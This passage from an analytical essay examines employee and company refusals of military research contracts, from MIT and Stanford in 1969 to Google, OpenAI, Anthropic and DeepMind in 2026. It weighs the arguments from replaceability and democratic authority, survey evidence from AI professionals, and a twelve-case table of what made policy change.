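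A utilitarian can reply that George's refusal would not help the keener chemist's victims. This is a strong reply if George would slow the research down. But technology companies don't promise the Pentagon slow work, so a company that wants to use this argument has to show that it would do the job differently from its replacement. Google might be able to, since a more accurate model could mean fewer strikes on the wrong building. The limits in its contract would be weaker support, because they are reportedly worded only as things the military "should not" do.

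Being replaceable can't be a complete excuse. Otherwise an accountant could justify falsifying a firm's books by saying the firm would just hire someone else to do it. But it does affect how much we can reasonably ask of people, because someone who gives up a career to withdraw a contribution that nobody will miss sacrifices a lot to achieve little.

### Democratic authority

Another argument against giving employees a say is that, in a democracy, decisions about national defense belong to people whom voters can remove. On this view, engineers and executives who limit what the military may do with a product are making part of that decision themselves. They should therefore supply the product and argue for limits through politics, like other citizens.

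Smith came close to this in his 2018 post. He stressed that civilian authorities, including Congress and the courts, control the US military, and promised that Microsoft would lobby for laws on the responsible use of AI. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, was blunter. In a letter to investors when Palantir listed its shares in 2020, he wrote that Silicon Valley's engineers may know more than most people about software, but not about "what justice requires".

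Pentagon officials made the same case against Anthropic in February 2026. They told Axios that they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or to swiftly deploy autonomous weapons. They objected mainly to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security, especially during a technological race with China. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of having a "God complex".

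The worry behind the insult is serious. People who like Amodei's limits might object if an executive they distrust had the same power. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Whether or not he was right, an unelected businessman decided whether an army at war could carry out an operation.

The best reply is that refusing to sell something is different from governing. When a company declines a contract, the government can still buy from someone else, build its own system or ask Congress for a law that compels the company to supply it. A pacifist who doesn't join a volunteer army isn't taking over the powers of Congress, and many democracies let conscientious objectors refuse to fight even during a draft. A contract restriction does limit how the military can use a product in its operations, but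 only if the government agreed to it.

This reply is weaker when there are few suppliers. If one lab refuses, the Pentagon can go to another, but a joint refusal by every leading lab begins to work like a veto. The Google and OpenAI employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" hoped for such a refusal on two specific uses. Coordination makes dissent more effective, but it also strengthens the democratic objection. Congress could still override a joint refusal, and if it did so openly, voters could judge the result.

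The second reply is that the law may lag behind the technology, so voters and their representatives may not have considered every lawful use. In a leaked memo to staff, quoted by Lovely, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon may legally buy private data about Americans from companies that obtained it lawfully, and could then use AI to analyze it at scale and build profiles of people's movements and loyalties. He wrote that, near the end of the negotiations, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's existing terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Amodei was a party to the dispute, but if he was right, the phrase mattered because the law did not already forbid the practice.

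A defender of the Pentagon can answer that companies should campaign for a better law and follow the current one in the meantime. That would be more convincing if Congress had debated this kind of surveillance and decided to allow it. When a law predates a technology, a use of that technology may be lawful only because nobody has decided whether to allow it. Smith seems to have agreed that existing law was incomplete, since he thought AI raised policy issues that the country still needed to address. This weakens the claim that Amodei was overruling the voters, though it doesn't show that he drew the limits in the right places.

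People who can't vote in American elections also have much less reason to defer to the government those elections produce. Liguori is an Italian living in London, and many of her former colleagues at DeepMind are in a similar position. Smith acknowledged in 2018 that employees who were citizens of other countries might not want to work on certain projects.

Together, these replies seem strong enough to defend an individual's refusal and a company's right to turn down a contract. They are less helpful to employees who want to overrule their managers, since neither the managers nor the petitioners were elected.

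### What AI professionals think

Employees who protest do not necessarily speak for their colleagues. Before the research stoppage at MIT on March 4, 1969, eighteen professors opposed it in *Public Statement* (Abkowitz, Bloomfield and colleagues, 1969). They supported the day's discussions but thought that a stoppage prejudged the questions to be discussed. They also thought it implied that MIT's research was antisocial, when most of it was pure science or served purposes such as pollution control. They did not want the whole university's name linked to other people's protest, but they were not defending weapons work.

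In 2019, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the best-known survey on the subject. It asked people with AI skills at US-based AI companies how they felt about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects. Of the 160 who answered, 38% were positive, 39% neutral and 24% negative. Only 7% felt extremely negative.

The researchers also asked people which reason they found "most convincing" for working on a Pentagon AI contract or grant, and which for not working on one. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) took their report's title from one respondent's reason for doing the work, "cool projects", and another's reason against it, "expanding the efficiency of the murderous American war machine". Gupta (2020), in a summary of the report, lists doing good and working in interesting research areas among the main attractions. He adds that people's willingness depended on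 the area of work and on whether they had experience of Pentagon funding.

The sample is small, and CSET sent the survey to several thousand people. Those who replied may have had stronger feelings than the rest, in either direction. Being neutral about working on a Pentagon project is also different from approving of any lawful use.

People's views on military work depend heavily on what the military would do with it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military applications, particularly logistics. In a 2021 survey cited by CSET, RAND described various ways the military might use AI to software engineers and other technical staff, and asked how comfortable they were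 with each. Engineers at Silicon Valley companies were comfortable with many of the uses, but noticeably less so with those involving lethal force.

If opinion hasn't changed much since these surveys, the Google employees who asked the company in April 2026 to refuse all classified work were probably in a minority among AI professionals. Those who wanted only a ban on fully autonomous weapons may well have been in the majority. But the surveys all predate ChatGPT and the war with Iran. In May, Andrias (2026) wrote in *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too* that the people who know AI most intimately were "increasingly alarmed by what they are building and for whom". She may be right, but only a new survey would show how many of them are alarmed about military work in particular.

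Employees who favor defense work are also affected by how much say their colleagues get. Some think they are protecting their country, and others enjoy the technical problems. At OpenAI, some staff supported the partnership with the arms company Anduril while others objected. A right to refuse defense work affects supporters little, because they can go on doing it, but a staff veto would take the work away from them.

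### A seat at the table

Employees who dislike a military contract can still think they should stay. They expect their company to work with the military anyway, and they believe that insiders trusted by its leaders can improve the terms, an influence they would lose by resigning.

Hassabis is the best-known defender of this view. After he failed to get an independent board for DeepMind, he put his energy "into creating real trust" (quoted in Turner) so that he could help decide safety issues when they came up.

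Smith applied similar reasoning to a whole company, arguing in Microsoft's post that withdrawing from the military market would reduce the company's opportunity to join the public debate about how to use new technology responsibly. That is doubtful. The physicists who refused missile-defense money had plenty of influence on the debate, arguably because they refused it, and Anthropic kept briefing officials after the Pentagon excluded it. A supplier may learn more about what the military wants, but it also has a reason not to criticize its customer.

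DeepMind's history is also discouraging. According to Lovely, its founders turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much, because they thought Mark Zuckerberg didn't share their ethical concerns. Google agreed to an independent ethics board, which met only once, in 2015. The founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, but stayed after it raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff.

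Turner asks what Hassabis's position at Google has achieved. Google's classified agreement contained no binding concession to the employees who had raised ethical concerns, and Turner asks when their influence would secure one if it couldn't in such a clear case. He admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but says the terms were already close to the worst that Turner himself had thought possible.

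Hassabis, like Dean, could have argued hard in private and lost. Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review suggests that insiders sometimes succeed, although it isn't known whether Hassabis was involved. Still, OpenAI's firmer wording suggests that better terms were available, so the evidence favors Turner on the Pentagon agreement.

Leaving doesn't necessarily work better. The agreement survived Turner's resignation, as he presumably expected. Liguori's departure helped win a concession on Google's ban on criticism, but she did this by speaking publicly, which she could not easily have done as an employee. Whether someone has more influence inside or outside an organization depends a good deal on their access to the people who make decisions, which most engineers lack.

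That access can also shrink. Hassabis no longer runs DeepMind. He is now its chair, "advising across models and research", according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs daily operations and reports to Pichai, according to Fortune (2026), though Pichai may still listen to Hassabis.

The argument for staying is also hard for employees to refute while they still work at the company. The worse a company's contracts become, the more it seems to need people who object to them, so someone could use the argument to justify staying through anything. Those who stay also keep their salaries, which gives them a reason to overestimate their influence. They can guard against this by deciding in advance which contract would make them leave. Turner thinks the people who signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons had already made that decision by signing it.

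## What determined whether policy changed

By a generous count, dissenters got at least part of what they wanted in about half of the main disputes since 1969. No single condition distinguishes those disputes from the rest. The table below compares twelve of the main disputes. Some entries are judgments based on limited evidence, especially those on whether leaders disagreed in private and how hard the dissenters were to replace.

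| Case | Contract's weight in the budget | Easy to split off? | Dissenters replaceable? | Leaders divided? | Outside pressure | Customer's power to punish refusal | Outcome | How long it lasted | Work continued elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford classified research, 1969 | About an eighth of military contracts | Yes | Students yes, professors no | Yes | Antiwar movement | Weak | Ban | 57 years so far | Partly, at SRI |
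| Stanford Research Institute, 1969–70 | About half of SRI's revenue | Yes | Yes, few worked there | Committee yes, trustees no | Antiwar movement | Moderate | Separation without restrictions | Permanent | Yes, at SRI |
| MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, 1969–73 | Over a quarter of MIT's research spending | Yes | Yes, few worked there | Yes | Antiwar movement | Moderate | Trial of conversion, then separation | Trial 7 months, separation 53 years so far | Yes, at Draper |
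| University of Michigan, 1971–72 | One laboratory had 90% of classified projects | Yes | Professors no | Yes, faculty against regents | Antiwar movement | Moderate | Weak limits, then separation | Looser rules today | Yes, at the separated institute |
| Missile-defense pledge, 1985–86 | One source of money among several | Yes | Yes, ten proposals per grant | Some university presidents critical | Doubts in Congress | Moderate, with threats | No change in university policy | – | Yes, with other researchers |
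| Google and Maven, 2018 | About 0.01% of revenue | Yes | AI researchers no | Perhaps | Heavy press coverage | Weak | Non-renewal and a promise not to build weapons | Promise under 7 years | Yes, mainly at Palantir |
| Microsoft's Army headset, 2019 | Under 1% of revenue | Partly | Mostly | No sign of it | Light | Weak | No change | – | Stayed at Microsoft until 2025 |
| Project Nimbus, 2021–24 | Under 1% of revenue | No, by contract | Mostly | Lawyers worried, managers firm | Activists and press | Strong, by contract | No change, about 50 fired | – | Stayed at Google and Amazon |
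| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Small | Yes | Mostly | No sign of it | Press investigation | Weak | Some services cut off | No reversal reported | Reportedly, at a competitor |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Up to $200 million over two years | Yes | Management itself refused | No sign of it | Support from rivals' staff | Very strong, and used | Limits kept, contract lost | Still in force | Yes, at rivals |
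| OpenAI, 2026 | Small | No | AI researchers no | Chief executive called the deal rushed | Customers switched to Claude | Very strong | Tighter limit on surveillance | No reversal reported | Stayed at OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Small | No | A few no, most perhaps | Chief scientist backed Anthropic | Moderate | Very strong | Agreement unchanged | – | Stayed at Google |

### The contract and the work

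The size of a contract affects what refusing it costs, but is a poor guide to whether managers will refuse. Maven best fits the expectation that small contracts are easier to give up, but the Army headset and Nimbus were also small for such large companies, and the companies kept them. MIT fits it worst, because it gave up a laboratory responsible for over a quarter of its research spending. Bridger's history dissertation, *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (2011), reports that MIT then had to scramble for money for graduate students and researchers.

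A small contract can also lead to a large one, so a company that turns down the small one may be risking its place in the market for large ones. In These Times cites a Brown University report finding that the five largest military and intelligence contracts with big technology companies totaled more than $62 billion between 2019 and 2022.

How easily an organization can split off the work seems to affect how policy changes more than whether it changes. MIT, Stanford and Michigan all had laboratories that could survive on their own, and all three universities gave them up, except that MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory. Bridger suggests two reasons for this exception. Lincoln had produced criticism of antiballistic missiles, while the Instrumentation Laboratory, which MIT gave up, made guidance systems for an unpopular weapon. Lincoln was also in the suburbs, where MIT could put its remaining classified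 work without provoking the campus.

Converting a laboratory to other work was hard even when another agency was ready to take it over. In 1970 NASA gave up its electronics center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the Department of Transportation took it over. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reported that only about 90 of the center's roughly 250 physicists were expected to stay.

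Dissenters at an AI lab whose military customers use its general-purpose model can only ask the lab to refuse the contract or to negotiate better terms, because separation and conversion are unavailable.

### The people on each side

Having scarce skills did not consistently determine who won these disputes. Stanford's students won a ban that has lasted 57 years, even though a university can replace students more easily than almost anyone else. DeepMind's researchers are much harder to replace, but they did not stop the Pentagon agreement. Scarcity best explains the outcome of Maven, where Google feared losing AI researchers.

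The students had an advantage unrelated to skill, because they could disrupt the campus and a faculty senate could respond by passing a rule. No technology company in the table has a comparable body. In a review of Bridger's later book, *Scientists at War*, Hymans (2016) suggests that American scientists lost influence over national policy partly because professors had lost power within their universities. By the 1980s, he writes, administrators dealt with the government, and the two groups thought alike. In 1985, the Tufts administration disregarded a faculty vote against missile-defense research, which supports his argument.

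Formal power is not enough to change policy either. Stanford's faculty had three years to act but did so only after the occupation. At Michigan, the faculty voted for strict limits and the regents rejected them. But divided leadership seems to matter most where each side has a vote. In 2026 Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, publicly backed Anthropic, but Google still signed with the Pentagon.

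### Pressure from outside

Outsiders were most effective when they could point to something specific. The best example is from 2025, when journalists described a store of intercepted phone calls that violated Microsoft's terms of service. Project Nimbus fits this pattern least well, since years of criticism did not change the contract, and its terms left managers little to concede.

Customers can also apply pressure by leaving. Belfield (2020) argued in *Activism by the AI Community* that a company serving the public is more exposed to public opinion than one like Palantir, which relies on large clients. This fits OpenAI's experience in 2026, when it tightened its surveillance clause within days of customers switching to Claude.

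Stanford and MIT both restricted military work even though some outside pressure went against the dissenters. Leslie found that when Stanford's dean of engineering wrote to alumni about the disruption, most of the hundreds who replied wanted him to be tougher on the students. At MIT, a union representing 860 laboratory employees threatened to seek an injunction if the university reduced its support for the research.

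The government can punish an organization for refusing. This threat probably mattered most in Google's agreement of April 2026, which the company signed less than two months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic fits this explanation worst, because it faced the harshest threats of any organization in the table and still refused.

Such threats also predate the AI labs. In 1969, Bridger writes, President Nixon withdrew his choice to head the National Science Foundation, a chemist who opposed his antiballistic missile program. In 1970, according to Physics Today, the House Armed Services Committee considered denying defense research money to universities where protesters disrupted speakers. The scale was new in 2026, when Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing business with one company.

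In most of the successes, managers could offer a concession that was less harmful to them than continuing the argument. Stanford gave up an eighth of its military contracts, Google gave up a minor subcontract and OpenAI changed a clause. This is probably the best general explanation, but it is a little circular, because often the only evidence that a concession was minor is that somebody made it. It also doesn't explain why Wayfair refused to give up a trivial sale, unless its managers feared the precedent.

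### Do signatures predict anything?

The number of signatures alone is a poor predictor of whether policy changed. The missile-defense pledge had the most signatures in the table, yet the program's university funding rose while scientists were signing. About 50 researchers threatened to boycott KAIST and received an assurance almost immediately.

MIT adopted a rule against developing weapons for deployment, even though most people who wrote to the panel reviewing its special laboratories favored the laboratories or the status quo. Bridger counted 173 letters and 254 petition signatures from these supporters. Opponents sent 25 letters and a statement with over a hundred signatures. In the fall, Time's *Universities* reported that the militants had little support on campus.

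The share of staff who sign looks like a slightly better predictor of policy change. It was far higher for the Maven letter, which succeeded, than for Google's letter of April 2026 or Microsoft's letter about the Army headset, which both failed. But that is only three letters, and the missile-defense pledge failed even though most professors in the top physics departments signed it.

Managers can learn more from a work stoppage than from a petition. Belfield notes that 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day in November 2018 over sexual harassment, and that the walkout helped end the company's practice of forcing full-time staff to settle complaints in private arbitration. But the protest also concerned the participants' own working conditions, and Google could meet the demand without losing a customer.

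### What scholars have concluded

Scholars of the Cold War cases disagree more about whether the events mattered than about what happened. In an early account of the MIT dispute, the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin (1972) argued that administrators tried to accommodate as many interests as possible and "pleased few" (quoted in Bridger). She thought conflict over research was inevitable because people disagree about what technology is for.

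Nelkin's list of the criteria for approving laboratory contracts supports her reading, because it shows that MIT's committee was partly managing a dispute. The committee considered a project's intellectual challenge and national importance, but also whether people at MIT would view it favorably and whether they would immediately identify it with a weapon.

Leslie judged the separated Draper Laboratory more harshly, writing that "nothing had changed except on paper." The missiles that Draper went on to guide are good evidence for this, and Lincoln is further evidence. In 1986 a second MIT panel found that Lincoln had not followed the recommendation to broaden its civilian work, and by then about a quarter of its budget had come from the missile-defense program.

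Bridger gives the protesters more credit. She argues that they forced weapons researchers to think about the uses of their work, set a precedent for limits on what a university will manage, and helped prepare scientists to oppose missile defense in the 1980s. But she thinks protest also helped push military research toward places with fewer protesters. In 1970 the president of Northeastern University, Asa Knowles, told an audience including defense contractors that his students were more sympathetic to "the establishment". The Pentagon's Project THEMIS also gave $88 million over three years to universities in 42 states, favoring departments that had done little defense work.

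Knowles's speech is good evidence that at least one university saw an opportunity in the unrest elsewhere. Project THEMIS is weaker evidence, because it grew out of a 1965 policy of spreading research money more widely, which predated most of the campus protests. Hymans also objects that Bridger mainly studied elite scientists, so she can't show that those at less famous universities cared less about the ethics of their work. He adds that spreading research across more states could have increased scientists' influence by giving more members of Congress a reason to listen to them.

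In *Disrupting Science*, Moore (2007) studied three groups of activist scientists between 1945 and 1975. She found that even as they succeeded, their public arguments about the morality of military research helped weaken scientists' authority to speak for science, although scientific claims themselves became more important in politics. She also names new regulation, pollution and the thalidomide scandal as causes. If Moore is right, the physicists of the 1980s had to persuade a public that earlier scientists had helped make skeptical of experts.

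Belfield's explanation of the AI protests is the most relevant to the labs. He attributed the protests' early success to a shared culture and high demand for scarce skilled workers. He also took five factors from research on unions and judged that four favored AI staff: the product, the technology of production, the state of the economy and the workers' commitment. The exception was the rules of bargaining.

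He also warned that universities might train many more people, that newcomers might not share the older researchers' values, and that companies might move from research to routine implementation. He was less sure how long the gains would last, and wrote that activism had "temporarily paused" relations between the military and technology companies, "and perhaps lastingly complicated" them. Google's return to military work suggests that the pause was temporary.

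### Have staff lost influence since 2018?

Several people who have studied or reported on these protests think they succeed less often than they used to. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, calls successes "increasingly infrequent" and argues that this is partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that they cannot cancel under pressure from workers. Current and former Google employees told Nolan much the same in May 2026.

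The comparison depends heavily on Maven, though. Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce all refused their employees' demands in 2018 and 2019, before most of the changes that people now blame for the decline. Emily Mazo, who studies tech labor at Columbia University, told Tech Policy Press that from roughly 2014 to 2019 workers organized mostly around outside issues such as government contracts and immigration. Maven was therefore an unusual victory in an unusually active period, so almost anything that followed would look like a decline.

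Four changes could still have weakened staff:

- **Layoffs.** Meta and Microsoft have cut 23,000 jobs between them while spending tens of billions more on AI, according to The Next Web. People who fear for their jobs are less likely to sign a letter. This probably affects ordinary engineers more than leading researchers.
- **Automation.** A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that as automation shrinks the workforce, it gets harder to organize the kind of protest that ended Google's work on Maven. Automation also makes each remaining engineer easier to do without.
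- **Rivals.** Palantir was ready to take over Maven in 2018, so willing competitors are nothing new. But several companies now sell general models that can do much the same work, which makes it easier for the Pentagon to switch.
- **Government threats.** This is the clearest change. When Google gave up Maven, it lost only some goodwill in Washington.

Top AI researchers are still scarce. In a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, advised researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disagreed with a company, because there weren't enough of them to go around. The estimates of their number that Belfield cites range from 22,400 to 300,000.

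Employees who are hard to replace have bargaining power only if they might quit. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of AI workers said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. About a dozen Google employees resigned over Maven. Only four are publicly known to have resigned over Google's military work in 2026, although the company was much larger by then. Some other employees may never have had the chance to object. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said that many colleagues did not know about the agreement because Google had not clearly told them.

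The claim of decline therefore seems right about military contracts at Google but too broad for staff in general. In 2026 OpenAI amended its agreement, and Google stopped holding former employees in Britain to its ban on criticism. Meta let employees pause a data-collection program they disliked, though for only 30 minutes at a time. Staff can still win concessions that do their employer little harm. Refusing the Pentagon has become much more harmful to a company, and the scarcity of researchers has not given staff enough leverage to offset that. If AI does more of the research, that scarcity will matter less.

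### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress was also changing military research while the universities argued about it. The Mansfield Amendment, Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), limited the Pentagon to research with a clear military purpose. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, objected that the Pentagon planned to spend $311 million on basic academic research that year, more than the National Science Foundation's $277 million. He hoped to cut the Pentagon's spending to a quarter of the foundation's by mid-1971.

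The Pentagon first replied that it already funded only relevant work and expected no new kind of review. Mansfield was angry, and the deputy defense secretary then ordered project managers to state in writing the military purpose of each new project. An official told *Physics Today* (*Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, 1970) that the amendment would remove less money than a general 13–15% cut in the Pentagon's basic and applied research. By July the Air Force said it was mainly using the amendment to decide which programs should bear that cut.

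The Mansfield Amendment became law in November 1969, too late to have caused Stanford's ban in April or the weapons rule that MIT adopted that fall. It put pressure on open, basic research, which the universities had deliberately exempted from their bans. It didn't threaten work on missile guidance, which had an obvious military purpose.

The budget cut makes it harder to judge what the bans achieved. Stanford's military contracts had dropped by $2.3 million by early 1971, but a cut of 13–15% would by itself have removed $2.1–2.5 million. If the ban and the cut both had their full effect, Stanford must have replaced some of the lost money with new open contracts. The totals therefore don't measure how much military work the ban prevented.

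### Cases that nobody recorded

Twelve cases are too few to separate the effects of six possible causes, and the cases are not independent. Five took place at Google or Microsoft, where managers and staff had both learned from earlier disputes. All twelve are also fairly well known. A small petition that a manager ignored would not be in the table, so staff probably fail more often than these cases suggest.

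Quiet successes are also missing from the record. In 1966 MIT's Fluid Mechanics Laboratory had $300,000 in military contracts, mostly related to missiles and spaceflight. Its researchers decided among themselves that this was unbalanced and looked for work on air pollution, desalination and medicine. By 1969, according to Bridger, outside funding had doubled and only 35% of it was military. Military funding had probably fallen by less than a third in dollars, but the change happened without a building occupation. It is known partly because one of the laboratory's professors, Ronald Probstein, described it at the March 4 meeting.

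There may be many more cases like this. An engineer can decline to join a project, or a manager can decide not to bid because the staff would be upset, without the public knowing. Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest became known only because Bloomberg obtained the records.

Moore argues that counting policy changes leaves out what activists learn from defeat. Later groups use earlier failures as models or as examples of what to avoid. DeepMind's staff, for instance, began organizing a union the year after their 2024 letter failed.
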